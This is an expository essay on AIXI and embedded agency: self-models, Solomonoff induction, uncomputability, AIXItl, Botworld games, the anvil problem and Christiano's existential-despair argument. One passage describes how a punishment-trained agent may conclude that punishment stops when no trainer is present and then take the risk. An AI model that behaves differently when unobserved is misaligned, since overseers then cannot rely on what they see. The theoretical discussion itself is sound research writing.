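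The length limit is much less of an obstacle than the time limit. The instruction to run all programs of up to l bits for t steps is short, and larger values of l and t add only a few digits. Twenty bits is probably too few for the agent's own description, but with a limit of several thousand bits, the agent's hypotheses could well include that description, though it would time out whenever the agent tried to use it.

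Dewey remarked that in self-modelling, the agent being predicted is only as smart as the agent predicting it. That is true of the agent as a whole, but a single hypothesis inside the agent has to make the prediction, and the calculation shows how much smaller that hypothesis is. The calculation counts against predicting the agent by simulating it, but not against using shortcuts. For example, the hypothesis "After pressing the button, the agent does nothing" is correct and takes very few steps to evaluate. Taylor allowed that learned self-models might work without anyone understanding why, though she saw signs that naive versions would not.

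By the end, Dewey and Taylor agreed that the difficulty is how an agent can form sensible expectations about a computation too large for it to carry out, such as its own. Researchers call this general problem logical uncertainty, and call it Vingean reflection when the computation belongs to an agent that can out-think the one making the forecast. Dewey proposed treating self-modelling as an application of these problems, and Taylor replied that she knew of nothing specific that did not fit.

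### Must a map inside the territory be smaller than the territory?

Another argument against complete self-models concerns space instead of time. Demski and Garrabrant observe that an embedded agent could model its environment in every detail only if it also modelled itself in every detail, and that self-model would be as big as the whole agent. "An agent can't fit inside its own head," they write. A quine doesn't refute this, because an agent's memory also holds data that change as it runs.

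Suppose an agent has 1,000 bits of memory and uses 400 of them to describe the other 600. If those 600 bits can take every possible value, many different states must share a description, as in the room with five switches and a three-switch memory. But the agent may only ever be in a few of those states, and then each could have its own description. The agent could even use half its memory as an exact copy of the other half. The copy would describe the entire agent, including the copy itself, but would leave only half the memory for everything else.

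Whether the limit holds depends on how far the agent's state, or the world's, can be compressed. The usual measure is the length of the shortest program that prints a full description of it. A very short program can print a chessboard pattern of a million squares. Such patterns are rare because there are far fewer short programs than possible patterns. Fewer than one in 500 strings of 1,000 bits has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string. An agent whose memory is full of random noise therefore has no room for a second complete description of itself.

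Worlds that follow simple laws can be much easier to describe. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on an endless grid are black or white, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Patterns on this grid can carry out any computation, so in principle an agent could exist there. It could store the rule and a simple starting pattern in a small part of its memory, and together these would completely describe an infinite world with the agent in it. This description saves memory but takes more time to use, because to learn its own next act the agent would have to run the rule forward from the start, including through its own attempts to run the rule forward. Demski and Garrabrant write that an agent may know the true physics and initial conditions of its world and still work out the consequences only very approximately.

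Most self-models don't need to be complete. The delivery planner, for example, only has to predict whether it will still be searching at ten, which is one bit of information.

A recent version of the size argument looks at what an agent can do instead of what it can describe. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, treat an agent as a finite machine that runs inside an unbounded world, much like a pattern in the Game of Life. Since its internal memory is finite, some sequences of observations and acts are beyond it, and this remains true however much memory it has. They then define a quantity called interactivity:

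interactivity = K(future) − K(future | past).

Here K(future) is the length of the shortest program that prints the agent's future behaviour, and K(future | past) is the length of the shortest program that prints it given the past behaviour as input. An agent that always goes left scores close to zero because its future is simple, and one that chooses by coin toss scores close to zero because its past doesn't help predict its future. A high score requires behaviour that is complex but predictable from past behaviour. Lewandowski and colleagues prove that the highest score an agent can reach depends on its capacity.

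The experiments removed the outside world. Each agent observed only its own acts, and it earned reward when a predictor that kept learning could forecast those acts better than a frozen copy of the same predictor. Standard deep networks, which use a nonlinear function called ReLU, lost the ability to earn this reward and ended up producing acts with no predictable structure. Deep networks without ReLU settled into a slowly shifting wave of acts, and deeper ones scored higher. So even an agent that fully controls what it observes can be limited by its own capacity, and a larger agent can behave in more complicated ways, which gives its self-model more to predict. However, these agents were rewarded for behaving in ways that a fixed model of them would predict less well, and an agent with a more routine job, such as booking vans, may never need to do that.

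## Why is AIXI missing from its own set of hypotheses?

AIXI has unlimited memory and time, so it doesn't face the limits that keep a robot or a brain from modelling itself in full. It is still missing from its own hypotheses because they include only computable worlds, and AIXI is not computable. The proof is a diagonal argument that starts from how AIXI predicts.

### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff published the method in 1964. Suppose a source has printed ten 0s and someone wants to know what comes next. Solomonoff's method considers every program that could have printed those digits and gives the shorter ones more weight. For a string of digits x, it computes

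M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the length of p in bits. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine prints x if coin tosses supply its program, since any particular ten-bit program comes up with probability 2^(−10). The probability that the next digit is 1 is then

M(1 | x) = M(x1) / M(x),

where x1 is the string x followed by a 1.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but three programs are enough to show how a step works. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) uses two of them as examples. All three lengths are made up.

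| Program | Length | Weight | Fits ten 0s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | yes |
| Print 0 and 1 in turn | 6 bits | 1/64 | no |
| Print ten 0s, then 1 forever | 8 bits | 1/256 | yes |

The two programs that fit have a total weight of 1/32 + 1/256 = 9/256. Only the last one prints a 1 next, so the probability of a 1 is 1/256 divided by 9/256, or 1/9. If a 1 comes, only the last program still fits.

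These weights depend on the programming language. In a sufficiently odd language, "ten 0s, then 1s" has a shorter program than "0 forever", and the method would predict a 1 after ten 0s. Neth accepts that predictions made with different languages converge as the data grow, but objects that computable approximations to those predictions do not always converge.

If a computable process generates the digits, with or without randomness, the predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also gives a guarantee that holds for every sequence. It measures a predictor's loss on each digit as −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to that digit. The loss is one bit if that probability was 1/2 and zero if it was 1. The total loss of a mixture of predictors exceeds that of any member by at most a fixed amount, which depends on the member's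 starting weight. For a member with a starting weight of 1/1024, the difference is at most ten bits, however long the sequence runs.

### From predicting to acting

Hutter introduced AIXI in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). At each step the agent performs an act a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. A hypothesis ν is now a possible world, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each series of percepts for each series of acts. AIXI mixes all these worlds:

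ξ(percepts | acts) = Σ w(ν) × ν(percepts | acts), summed over all worlds ν.

The weight w(ν) is 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length of the shortest program for ν. If h is the history so far and the agent has two steps left, it chooses

a₁ = argmax(a₁) Σ(e₁) max(a₂) Σ(e₂) (r₁ + r₂) × ξ(e₁e₂ | h, a₁a₂).

Here argmax(a₁) picks the act that makes the rest of the formula largest, Σ(e₁) sums over the possible percepts, and max(a₂) takes the best value any second act would give. A longer lifetime adds more pairs of max and Σ.

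Suppose only two worlds fit the history. In the first, going left gives a reward of 1 and going right gives 0. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The first world's program is one bit shorter, so the first world has probability 2/3 and the second has probability 1/3. Whichever way the agent goes first, it learns from the reward which world it is in, and can then get a reward of 1 for certain at the second step. Going left first therefore has an expected total reward of 2/3 + 1, and going right first has 1/3 + 1, so the agent goes left.

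The certain 1 at the second step comes from max(a₂). The formula assigns probabilities to percepts but not to the agent's own actions. Instead, it assumes that the agent will always take the best action. Suppose a motor fault will make the robot go left both times. Going left first is then worth only 2/3 + 2/3. AIXI can account for the fault only as a fact about the world, such as "from the second step on, the command to go right has no effect".

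*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its world as two machines. Each has a work tape that the other can't read, and they are linked only by a tape for acts and a tape for percepts. So the agent's own calculations are not part of any world it considers. This setup would still allow a world to contain a second machine that does the same calculations, but computability rules that out.

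### A bad sequence for every computable predictor

Take any program that reads the digits so far and returns a probability that the next one is 1. Another program can use it to print a sequence as follows:

1. Run the predictor on the digits printed so far.
2. If it gives 1 a probability above 1/2, print 0. Otherwise print 1.
3. Go back to step 1.

For example, Laplace's rule gives 1 a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of digits so far + 2). At the start this is 1/2, so the program prints 1. The rule then gives 2/3, so the program prints 0. The rule returns to 1/2 and the program prints 1, then the rule gives 3/5 and the program prints 0. The resulting sequence, 101010..., is easy to continue, but Laplace's rule never gives the next digit more than an even chance.

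Adding a test for alternating digits would help no more than patching PREDICT did. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of argument against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to formalise inductive reasoning. In Sterkenburg's restatement, Putnam required a method to be computable and to eventually pick up every computable pattern, and proved that no method can meet both requirements.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, used this to derive a minimum size for a good predictor. The program that prints the bad sequence is the predictor plus a few lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Suppose a predictor can learn every sequence that has a program of up to 1,000 bits. If the predictor were much shorter than 1,000 bits, its own bad sequence would also have a program of under 1,000 bits, and the predictor would have to learn it,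 which it cannot do. The predictor must therefore be roughly 1,000 bits long or more.

This limit applies to predictors that must succeed on every sequence up to a given complexity. A tiny predictor that always outputs 0 makes no more mistakes once a sequence settles into endless 0s, however complicated the beginning was.

Legg also describes a predictor that comes close to the minimum size. It stores one number, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. At each step it runs all programs of up to n bits side by side until that many of them have printed enough digits, then follows one whose output matches the data. The number takes about n bits to write down, but no general method can compute it, because that would mean finding out which programs stop. So the predictor exists for every n, but for large n nobody could find it. Legg also proves that, above some level of complexity,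 a given formal system cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all the sequences up to that level. He puts the level at around 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of system and machine.

These results limit practical prediction less than they seem to. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth digit, from some point on, takes fewer than 2^n steps to reach. Given n digits, it runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each and predicts using one whose output matches those digits. The sequences that need a complicated predictor are therefore ones that nobody could compute for long, since reaching the hundredth digit at that rate would take about 10^30 steps. For any sequence we could produce, the problem with this short predictor is that it is slow.

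### Why the bad sequence does not refute Solomonoff induction

The same construction works in principle against Solomonoff's M. It defines a sequence z in which M gives each digit a probability of at most 1/2, given the digits before it. M's value for the first t digits is therefore at most 2^(−t).

Suppose M were computable. Then some program q would print z, and M's sum would include q, so M's value could never fall below 2^(−|q|). If q had 500 bits, then after 501 digits the value would be at most 2^(−501) and also at least 2^(−500), which is impossible. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives this proof that no program computes M. It also follows that no program prints z. The convergence guarantee covers only data from computable processes, so z doesn't contradict it, although M predicts z no better than a coin toss would.

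A program can still approach M(x) from below, which makes M(x) lower semicomputable. It runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total once the output of a program p begins with x. The total never decreases, but at any point a slower program may later add to it, and ruling this out would require solving the halting problem.

A prediction is harder to approximate than M(x) because it is a ratio of two such totals. If the totals are currently 0.02 and 0.05, the estimate is 0.4, but if the denominator later rises to 0.08, the estimate drops to 0.25. The estimates eventually converge to the right value, so the predictions are limit computable, but no program can approach all of them from below.

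Whether Solomonoff's predictor belongs to its own class depends on what the class contains. If the class contains only computable rules for assigning probabilities, the predictor is outside it, because the mixture of all those rules is not computable. Leonid Levin, who made the theory rigorous around 1970, used a wider class that does contain its own mixture. It includes every rule whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, even rules that leave some probability unassigned because a program may stop printing. Sterkenburg describes this as a deliberate attempt to avoid diagonalisation, and compares it with allowing programs that never finish. In a list of all programs, the diagonal program causes no contradiction because, like Turing's H, it never finishes once it reaches its own number.

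In Levin's class, M is one of its own hypotheses. The drawback is that its probabilities for 0 and 1 can add up to less than 1. Anyone who wants to bet on the next digit will rescale them to add up to 1, but the rescaled predictor and the sequence z are again outside the class.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

AIXI uses a class of hypotheses like Levin's, and this class contains AIXI's mixture ξ. AIXI's forecast of percepts is therefore among its hypotheses, but its rule for choosing actions is not. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can carry out that rule.

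The proof uses a world that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else. If AIXI were computable, this world would be computable too, and AIXI would give it some weight, say 1/1000. In this world, AIXI would learn that its current behaviour earns nothing, and the average reward it expects from continuing would sink towards zero. This world's weight would not fall below 1/1000, because it would have predicted every percept correctly. Once the expected reward from continuing fell below 1/1000, AIXI would expect more from doing something else, and would do it. But AIXI can't do anything other than what AIXI does, so it can't be computable. The bookmaker who paid an agent to defy its own forecast set up the same conflict.

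Some worlds containing AIXI are therefore missing from its hypotheses. One example is a world with a terminal that takes any history typed into it and displays the act AIXI would choose next. If AIXI's class contained this world, a program could compute AIXI by running the world's rule and reading the screen, which is impossible. The class can contain a world whose screen only repeats the agent's last act, because the world receives that act as an input and copies it. AIXI can represent a world that records what AIXI has done, but not one that works out in advance what AIXI would do in every situation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) examines classes enlarged with oracles in an attempt to include the agent.

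Mathematicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank problems by how uncomputable they are. The bottom level contains the problems that ordinary programs can solve. The next level contains those that a program could solve with a halting oracle, which are exactly the limit computable problems. The level above that needs an oracle for the halting problem of programs that already have a halting oracle, and so on. The table gives the levels that Leike and Hutter found sufficient for AIXI. "Near-best" means that the expected reward is within some chosen margin of the maximum.

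| Version of AIXI | Exactly best acts | Near-best acts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime | 2 levels up | 1 level up |
| Endless lifetime, original definition | 3 levels up | 2 levels up |
| Endless lifetime, revised definition | 2 levels up | 1 level up |

Finding an exactly best act requires an extra level because of ties. If two acts are equally good, the agent may take either, but it first has to find out that they are equal, and two estimates that keep getting closer might still separate later. An agent that only needs a near-best act can stop once both estimates are accurate enough.

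The other extra level comes from the original definition of AIXI for an endless lifetime, which counts only futures that never end. Suppose one act gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues forever with no further reward. Under the original definition, AIXI ignores the reward of 1 and chooses the second act. Leike and Hutter revised the definition to count rewards even if the world ends afterwards. This gives a more sensible choice here and removes a level.

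With the revised definition, near-best AIXI is limit computable. A program can therefore keep improving its choice of act and be stopped at any time, though nobody would know how good the current choice was. Hutter claimed in 2003 that a program's guesses would converge on AIXI's exact act, which is more than these results establish. The table gives only upper limits. Leike and Hutter prove that no ordinary program can compute exactly best acts with a fixed lifetime or the revised definition, but they do not prove that both levels are necessary. They also show that even near-best acts are not limit computable for the original endless version on some universal machines.

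### AIXItl and the cost of a smaller class

To make AIXI's class of hypotheses small enough to compute with, Hutter considered keeping only worlds whose programs have at most l bits and run for at most t steps. The mixture of these worlds is computable, but by Taylor's calculation none of them can simulate the whole agent within t steps.

Hutter had a different complaint about this agent. It could outdo only agents that plan by brute force, and a brute-force chess program with a reasonable time limit plays badly. His better-known design, AIXItl, therefore puts the limits on policies, which are complete programs for choosing acts. Each policy must return an act together with a claim about how much reward it will go on to earn. AIXItl then works as follows:

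1. Before starting, it goes through every string of a set length and keeps those that are valid proofs that some policy never claims more than its true expected reward.
2. It discards policies longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, it runs every remaining policy for up to t steps. A policy that has not finished by then gets a claim of zero.
4. It performs the act that comes with the highest claim, receives a percept and returns to step 3.

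AIXItl needs the proofs because it can't compute the "true expected reward", which is the reward expected under ξ. A proof can show that a claim is not too high without giving the exact figure. Hutter shows that AIXItl always claims at least as much as any policy that stays within the limits and has a proof of the required length. This result doesn't cover policies that choose well but can't justify high claims in time, and he admits that there might be some.

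AIXItl breaks the time limit, since each cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t steps and the initial search through proofs takes even longer. Its text, like that of the agent in Taylor's calculation, fits within l bits for any sizeable l. Even if a suitable proof put AIXItl on its own list of policies, step 3 would stop the copy long before it finished and give it a claim of zero.

A better design might avoid much of this computation, but not all of it. Legg points out that his argument still works when computing time is taken into account, because reversing one digit takes almost no time. Suppose a predictor has to learn every sequence whose program has at most l bits and takes at most t steps per digit. If the predictor were comfortably within both limits, a program that reversed each of its predictions would also be within them, and the predictor would fail on a sequence it was supposed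 to learn. It must therefore come close to at least one of the limits or exceed it. This argument guarantees only a small excess, if any, whereas AIXItl's excess is enormous because it tries every policy in turn.

### What AIXI can represent

For any fixed l and t, AIXItl is an ordinary but extremely slow program. A world in which a robot runs AIXItl is therefore computable and is one of AIXI's hypotheses. If AIXI met such a robot, it would eventually learn to predict the robot's actions.

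AIXI can also represent much closer imitations of itself. Hutter describes a series of computable programs that start the endless approximation of AIXI's best value, stop after a set number of steps and perform the act that looks best so far. As the number of steps grows, their estimates approach the best achievable value, so AIXI's hypotheses include agents that imitate it more and more closely. Each of these agents still has weaknesses that AIXI lacks. Because it is computable, another program can run it and generate a sequence that it never learns to predict.

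AIXI can represent an exact copy of itself for a limited number of steps. Leike and Hutter observe that only finitely many situations can arise in a fixed lifetime, so a finite list can hold the best act for each. With two possible acts and two possible percepts, a list for ten steps has 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 512 = 1,023 one-bit entries. A world where a robot reads its acts from this list is computable, so AIXI gives it some weight. The list for twenty steps has over a million entries, so a world that uses it has a weight of less than 2^(−1,000,000), unless a much shorter program generates the same list.

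## Is that omission fatal to AIXI as a theory of agents?

Critics who call the omission fatal may mean that AIXI's definition contradicts itself, that its guarantees of good performance fail once the agent is part of its world, that it cannot represent its own death or alteration, or that it misleads engineers who try to approximate it.

Each complaint could be due to diagonalisation, which keeps AIXI's uncomputable rule for choosing acts out of its hypotheses. Another possible cause is the Cartesian boundary, the assumption that an agent and its world interact only through fixed channels for acts and percepts. Imagining a computable agent with the same fixed channels helps to tell which is responsible. If that agent would have the same trouble, diagonalisation is not the cause.

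### Does the definition contradict itself?

AIXI's definition does not assume that any program can compute AIXI. For every history, there is a fact about which act has the highest expected reward, even though no program can always find it, just as there is a fact about whether each program halts. Where two acts tie, any fixed rule can pick one. A commenter on LessWrong argued that AIXI's uncomputability brings a contradiction into every proof that relies on AIXI, but the contradiction in the diagonal proof comes from assuming that some program computes it.

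Leaving AIXI out of the hypotheses keeps its definition consistent. Hutter would have introduced a contradiction if he had required the hypotheses both to be computable and to include AIXI.

Uncomputability even gives AIXI an advantage as a predictor. Solomonoff induction stays within a fixed loss of every computable predictor. No computable predictor can do this, because each does badly on some sequence that another predicts well. Rob Bensinger, a persistent critic of AIXI, accepts this point.

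### What do AIXI's guarantees cover?

By definition, AIXI has the highest expected reward of any agent according to its own mixture of worlds. Hutter also showed that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every world and better in at least one. But Pareto optimality does not distinguish AIXI from other agents in the class of all computable worlds, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in that class.

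For any policy that goes right at some point, there is a computable world that gives a reward of 1 forever to an agent that goes left at that point, and nothing to an agent that goes right. The policy does worse in this world than always going left, so it can't do at least as well in every world.

Leike and Hutter also found that an unlucky choice of programming language can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Suppose the shortest program in some language describes a world where any act except going left permanently ends all reward. AIXI may then go left forever and never find out that the other acts were harmless. These results apply to an agent that is outside its world, so AIXI's guarantees were weaker than they looked even without embedding.

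Irreversible mistakes also limit the guarantees. In one computable world, going left cuts off all reward forever, and in another, going right does. No agent can be sure which way is safe before it has evidence about which world it is in, so a guarantee of eventually optimal behaviour makes sense only in worlds where agents can recover from their errors.

### Two games that an embodied AIXI loses

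Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a game that AIXI loses because its own machinery is part of the world. The Precommitment game takes place in Botworld, a simulated grid where every robot carries a small computer. Rob, the agent's robot, starts in the left of two cells with cargo worth $1. Omega, a robot whose shields Rob can't break, starts in the right cell with cargo worth $100. After five steps, Rob's score is the value of everything robots in the left cell are holding, so he scores 1 if he stays where he is.

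Omega is willing to swap its $100 for Rob's $1, but only if it can see that Rob is bound to keep his side of the bargain. It can't simulate Rob's whole program. Instead, it reads the first eight registers, or memory slots, of his computer and checks that they contain a particular short program, which drops the cargo and then waits. Rob can win as follows:

1. Move to the right cell, where Omega can inspect him.
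2. Put the required program into the eight registers.
3. Let that program drop the $1 while Omega drops the $100.
4. Leave the waiting loop and pick up the $100.
5. Go back to the left cell.

A short program written specially for the game does all this. AIXItl can't carry out step 2, even if the game is repeated endlessly so that it can learn the rules. Its actions go into a single output register, while other registers still hold its own program. AIXItl might understand what Omega wants, but none of its actions would provide that. Soares adds that AIXI itself would also fail in an imaginary Botworld with computers powerful enough to run it.

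His second game, HeatingUp, doesn't require anyone to read Rob's code. The table shows the payoffs.

| | Omega cooperates | Omega defects |
|---|---|---|
| Rob cooperates | Rob 2, Omega 2 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |
| Rob exploits | Rob 3, Omega 0 | Rob 1, Omega 1 |

Rob has to do a long calculation to find out how to exploit Omega, and this heats up his computer. Omega measures the temperature and defects if Rob gets hot. Rob would do best to avoid heavy calculation, cooperate and collect 2. But AIXItl runs an enormous number of programs before every act, even cooperating, so Omega defects and AIXItl gets 1.

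One commenter blamed the wiring between AIXItl and the robot, since bad wiring can defeat any program. If AIXItl's output could change every register, it could load the program that Omega wants to see. Soares replied that the robot might then stop running AIXItl after its first act, so the theorems about AIXItl would no longer apply to the robot. Another commenter suggested that the robot could save a backup of AIXItl, run whatever program AIXItl chose, and then reload the backup. AIXItl would treat each chosen program as a single act. This seems to solve the Precommitment game but not HeatingUp, because AIXItl would still have to do its usual calculations to choose a program.

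Soares accepted that some variant could probably be made to work. He claimed only that a physical AIXItl is not the best agent of its size, and the two games establish that. Cole Wyeth, a computer scientist who works on AIXI with Hutter, thinks such situations hardly ever occur. He suggests that a practical version of AIXI could choose some of its own computations the same way it chooses actions.

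The Cartesian boundary causes both defeats. AIXItl loses even though it is computable, because Omega responds to the agent's registers and heat, which the formalism does not count as actions.

### The anvil problem

Bensinger imagines someone finding a computer powerful enough to run AIXI, putting AIXI in charge of a robot, and rewarding it for scientific exploration. In his story, AIXI eventually drops an anvil on its own head to see what happens. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, calls this the anvil problem.

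According to Bensinger, AIXI has no hypothesis in which its experiences end, so it expects to go on receiving observations and rewards after the anvil has landed. He argues that adding programs that halt would not help much, because the instruction to halt makes a program longer and so reduces its weight. If the instruction takes ten bits, the program that halts when the anvil lands has about a thousandth of the weight of one that carries on. AIXI's past experience can't correct this, since both programs fit it.

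AIXI can, however, represent the end of its percepts. Its standard hypotheses include programs that at some point loop forever and produce no further percepts, and AIXI counts the reward after that point as zero. An anonymous AIXI specialist, whose comments Bensinger posted, added that a permanently black screen with the worst possible reward would work just as well. A computable world can produce that too. The specialist saw no need for AIXI to be among its own hypotheses, because an agent only has to know how its observations and rewards depend on its actions. Like any other learning agent, AIXI may still drop the anvil before it has learned that this is a bad idea.

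The specialist gave a similar answer about alterations to the agent. Suppose that from step 718, damage to the chip swaps the effects of two acts. When AIXI chooses the first act, it will see the robot perform the second. A world with this swap built in is computable, so AIXI can learn to choose the other act instead. If the damage changed the acts in an uncomputable way, AIXI could not learn the pattern, but no computable agent could either.

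This defence covers changes in the effects of AIXI's choices but not in how AIXI makes them, since no hypothesis about the world can alter the formula's assumption that AIXI will always choose the best act. However, many changes to an agent's reasoning can be redescribed as changes to the effects of its acts, in the same way as the motor fault that makes the robot go left.

### Where one defender found the boundary

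A commenter called Cyan pressed MIRI's researchers on this point. Humans learn that they have bodies and can die. If human learning is computable, Cyan argued, it would be strange for Solomonoff induction, which considers every computable hypothesis, to be unable to learn the same facts. AIXI can't consider an exact copy of itself, but it can consider a robot whose behaviour is arbitrarily close to its own. As evidence accumulated, AIXI should give more weight to worlds containing such a robot, and it would effectively have learned about its own body.

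An opponent granted that these worlds were among AIXI's hypotheses but doubted that they would ever get enough weight. The longer AIXI ran, the more accurate the imitation would have to be, and so the longer its program would become.

Cyan then gave up the argument for a different reason, after imagining one such program in detail. The program simulates the room, the camera, the robot's motors and a computable stand-in for the robot's processor, including its waste heat. At each step, AIXI supplies an act, which the program uses to set the voltage on the simulated robot's output wire. The program then works out what happens in the room and what signal comes back through the camera. But that signal never passes through the simulated processor to set the next voltage, because AIXI supplies the next act too. Cyan wrote "Found the Cartesian boundary!" and conceded to Soares.

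However detailed the simulation is, the processor in it doesn't control the robot. If a laser cuts the simulated processor in half, the simulated output wire will still carry whatever action AIXI chooses next, so the program predicts that the robot will keep carrying out AIXI's actions.

Cyan later wondered whether this was the right reading of Hutter's formula. On another reading, the program simulates the processor all the way to the output wire, and AIXI then discards any future where its own action differs from the simulated one. Hutter's definition supports the first reading, since it takes actions as inputs and assigns probabilities only to percepts.

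Cyan may have conceded too much, though. Another commenter, V_V, pointed out that AIXI also considers worlds where its actions control the output wire only up to some moment, after which another part of the world does. In one of these worlds, the wire goes dead when the anvil lands. AIXI can therefore represent the practical consequences of its death. But before the anvil falls, AIXI has seen nothing that favours this world over one where it keeps control.

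Diagonalisation explains little of this. A computable approximation of the processor would be accurate enough to predict the effect of an anvil. Dewey's button-pressing agent was computable and made much the same mistake. It expected to keep working when it would in fact be idle, because its planning also treated every future action as a free choice.

### Can AIXI learn to avoid the anvil?

According to Wyeth, Hutter has always insisted that AIXI would not drop an anvil on its head. He points out that people believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine. A commenter who had discussed the question with Hutter reported another reason. AIXI can watch its robot through a camera, as a person can watch their hand writing, so it will build a model of almost all its hardware, except perhaps the part that produces and stores its actions.

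Bensinger gives two reasons why punishing AIXI whenever it does something dangerous may not keep it safe until then. If a trainer punishes AIXI for approaching a cliff, it will notice that the punishments come from the trainer pressing a button. It may correctly predict that they will stop when nobody is there to press it, and go to the edge to find out. The punishments are also small and temporary, so AIXI might accept the risk if it thinks there could be a large reward at the bottom of the cliff.

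AIXI can't easily learn from the deaths of others either. A person who sees other people die can infer that they will die too, but AIXI has no hypothesis that it is the same kind of machine as the ones it sees. One commenter suggested an agent spread over several computers in different places. Whenever one was destroyed, the agent would lose its ability to see and act there. It could presumably learn from this to protect the remaining computers, including the last one.

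Wyeth considers how AIXI might learn from partial damage. Suppose engineers insert electrodes into the robot's chip, so that on twenty occasions the robot goes right when AIXI chose left. What AIXI learns depends on how it treats its own past. One version treats the acts that actually occurred as if it had chosen them. Like a player who takes over a video game from a clumsy friend, it concludes only that somebody chose badly. Another version recalculates what it would have chosen at each past step and compares that with what the camera recorded, so it can discover that something interfered with its acts on those twenty occasions.

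Wyeth proves that the second version deals with such interference as well as AIXI could. In symbols, let μ be the world, let f be a rule by which the chip's acts get changed, and let μ_f be a world that makes the same changes after receiving the acts. Then

expected reward of the second version, with its acts changed by f, in μ = expected reward of ordinary AIXI in μ_f.

If f is computable, μ_f is one of the worlds that AIXI considers. Wyeth argues from this that the second version would avoid the anvil. It learns from the electrodes that physical events in the chip can change its actions, so it has reason to expect, given what it knows of physics, that crushing the chip would change them permanently and might end all future reward.

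This last step is an informal argument, not a theorem. It assumes a very good approximation to AIXI and engineers who do careful, harmless tampering before they give the robot any powerful equipment. Wyeth also doubts that the agent could work out that it is part of the world merely from seeing that computers exist. Still, his argument is a serious reply to the claim that AIXI can never learn to protect itself. Even with this repair, AIXI is not among its own hypotheses.

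### Would an approximation conclude that its acts do nothing?

An approximation to AIXI runs on an ordinary computer, so, unlike AIXI itself, it can be part of a computable world. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues in *AIXI and Existential Despair* that this creates a worse problem than the anvil.

He imagines an approximation called A inside an indestructible box, which has one wire for input and another for output. The laws and starting conditions of the universe are simple enough for A to discover. Once A has a description of the universe, it takes another 10,000 bits to specify the two wires. Two hypotheses fit A's experience:

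- **Model 1:** A's acts set the signal on the output wire, everything else follows physical law, and A receives the signal from the input wire.
- **Model 2:** Everything follows physical law, including the computer that runs A. A receives the signal from the input wire, and the hypothesis makes no use of A's acts.

Both models predict A's experience perfectly, because the simulated computer in Model 2 produces the same acts as A. But Model 2 doesn't need to specify where A's acts enter the world, which Christiano estimates makes it about 10,000 bits shorter. Model 2 therefore gets nearly all the weight, and in Model 2, A's choices make no difference.

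This wouldn't matter if Model 1 decided the remaining cases, since Model 2 predicts the same reward for every act and so doesn't affect which act comes out best. But Christiano worries about models of intermediate length. His deliberately silly example, Model 3, is the same as Model 2 except that it predicts a large reward if A ever outputs a particular string of 19 digits. If this exception takes 100 bits to describe, Model 3 is still 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1. A will output the string, get no reward, and move on to a Model 4 with a different string. Christiano expects A's actual behaviour to differ in detail but be just as erratic.

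Wyeth objects that Hutter's definition gives the acts to every hypothesis as a free input, so no hypothesis has to explain where they come from. This helps Model 1 when the agent's program and hardware would take many bits to describe. Another commenter gives the example of a device that sends A's acts straight back to it. "It repeats what I send" is a much shorter hypothesis than one that computes complicated acts. But in Christiano's example, describing the physics also describes A with no extra bits, and Model 1 still has to specify where the free input enters. His argument seems to survive the objection there, though perhaps not in a world whose starting conditions are too complicated for A to know.

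Commenters also replied that the strange models should cancel out, because for every model that rewards a string of digits, another punishes it by the same amount and may be equally long. Wyeth also expects such models to cancel. Christiano had anticipated this reply and thought the cancellation outlandishly unlikely. It would have to be almost exact, because a model 9,900 bits shorter than Model 1 has 2^9,900 times its weight, and even a tiny imbalance between such models would outweigh Model 1. Neither side has proved anything about the size of the imbalance.

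The limits on A's self-knowledge might save it. A can easily check that Model 1 gets the output wire right, but checking Model 2 means simulating its own computer, which it can do for only a few steps. If A treats each of 12,000 unchecked digits as a coin toss, Model 2 loses 12,000 bits of support, more than it gains from being shorter. Christiano doesn't think a designer should rely on this. A sensible reasoner would take seriously a theory that had passed every test the reasoner could run, and A might also be able to observe its own circuits producing the signal before it reaches the wire.

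The Cartesian boundary causes this problem too, because an act is both a free input to A's hypotheses and a physical event inside the world they describe. Diagonalisation partly protects AIXI itself, since no computable physics could reproduce its rule for choosing acts in every situation. Model 2 therefore mainly threatens the approximations that people might build.

### Is a good enough stand-in sufficient?

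Defenders of AIXI have a more general reply to criticism of it as an ideal to aim for. They argue that if a program can carry out some better way of learning about the world, that program is already among AIXI's hypotheses, and AIXI would come to rely on it if it predicted better than the others.

Bensinger answers that containing a good reasoner is not enough. A machine that ran every possible program and treated them all alike would also contain a copy of him, but that would not make it reason any better. AIXI gives more weight to programs that predict its percepts, so it will favour one with a better understanding of bodies only if that understanding has already improved the program's predictions. Another gap in the defenders' reply is that even when AIXI relies on such a program for its forecasts, it still chooses acts with its own formula, which assumes that it will keep choosing freely.

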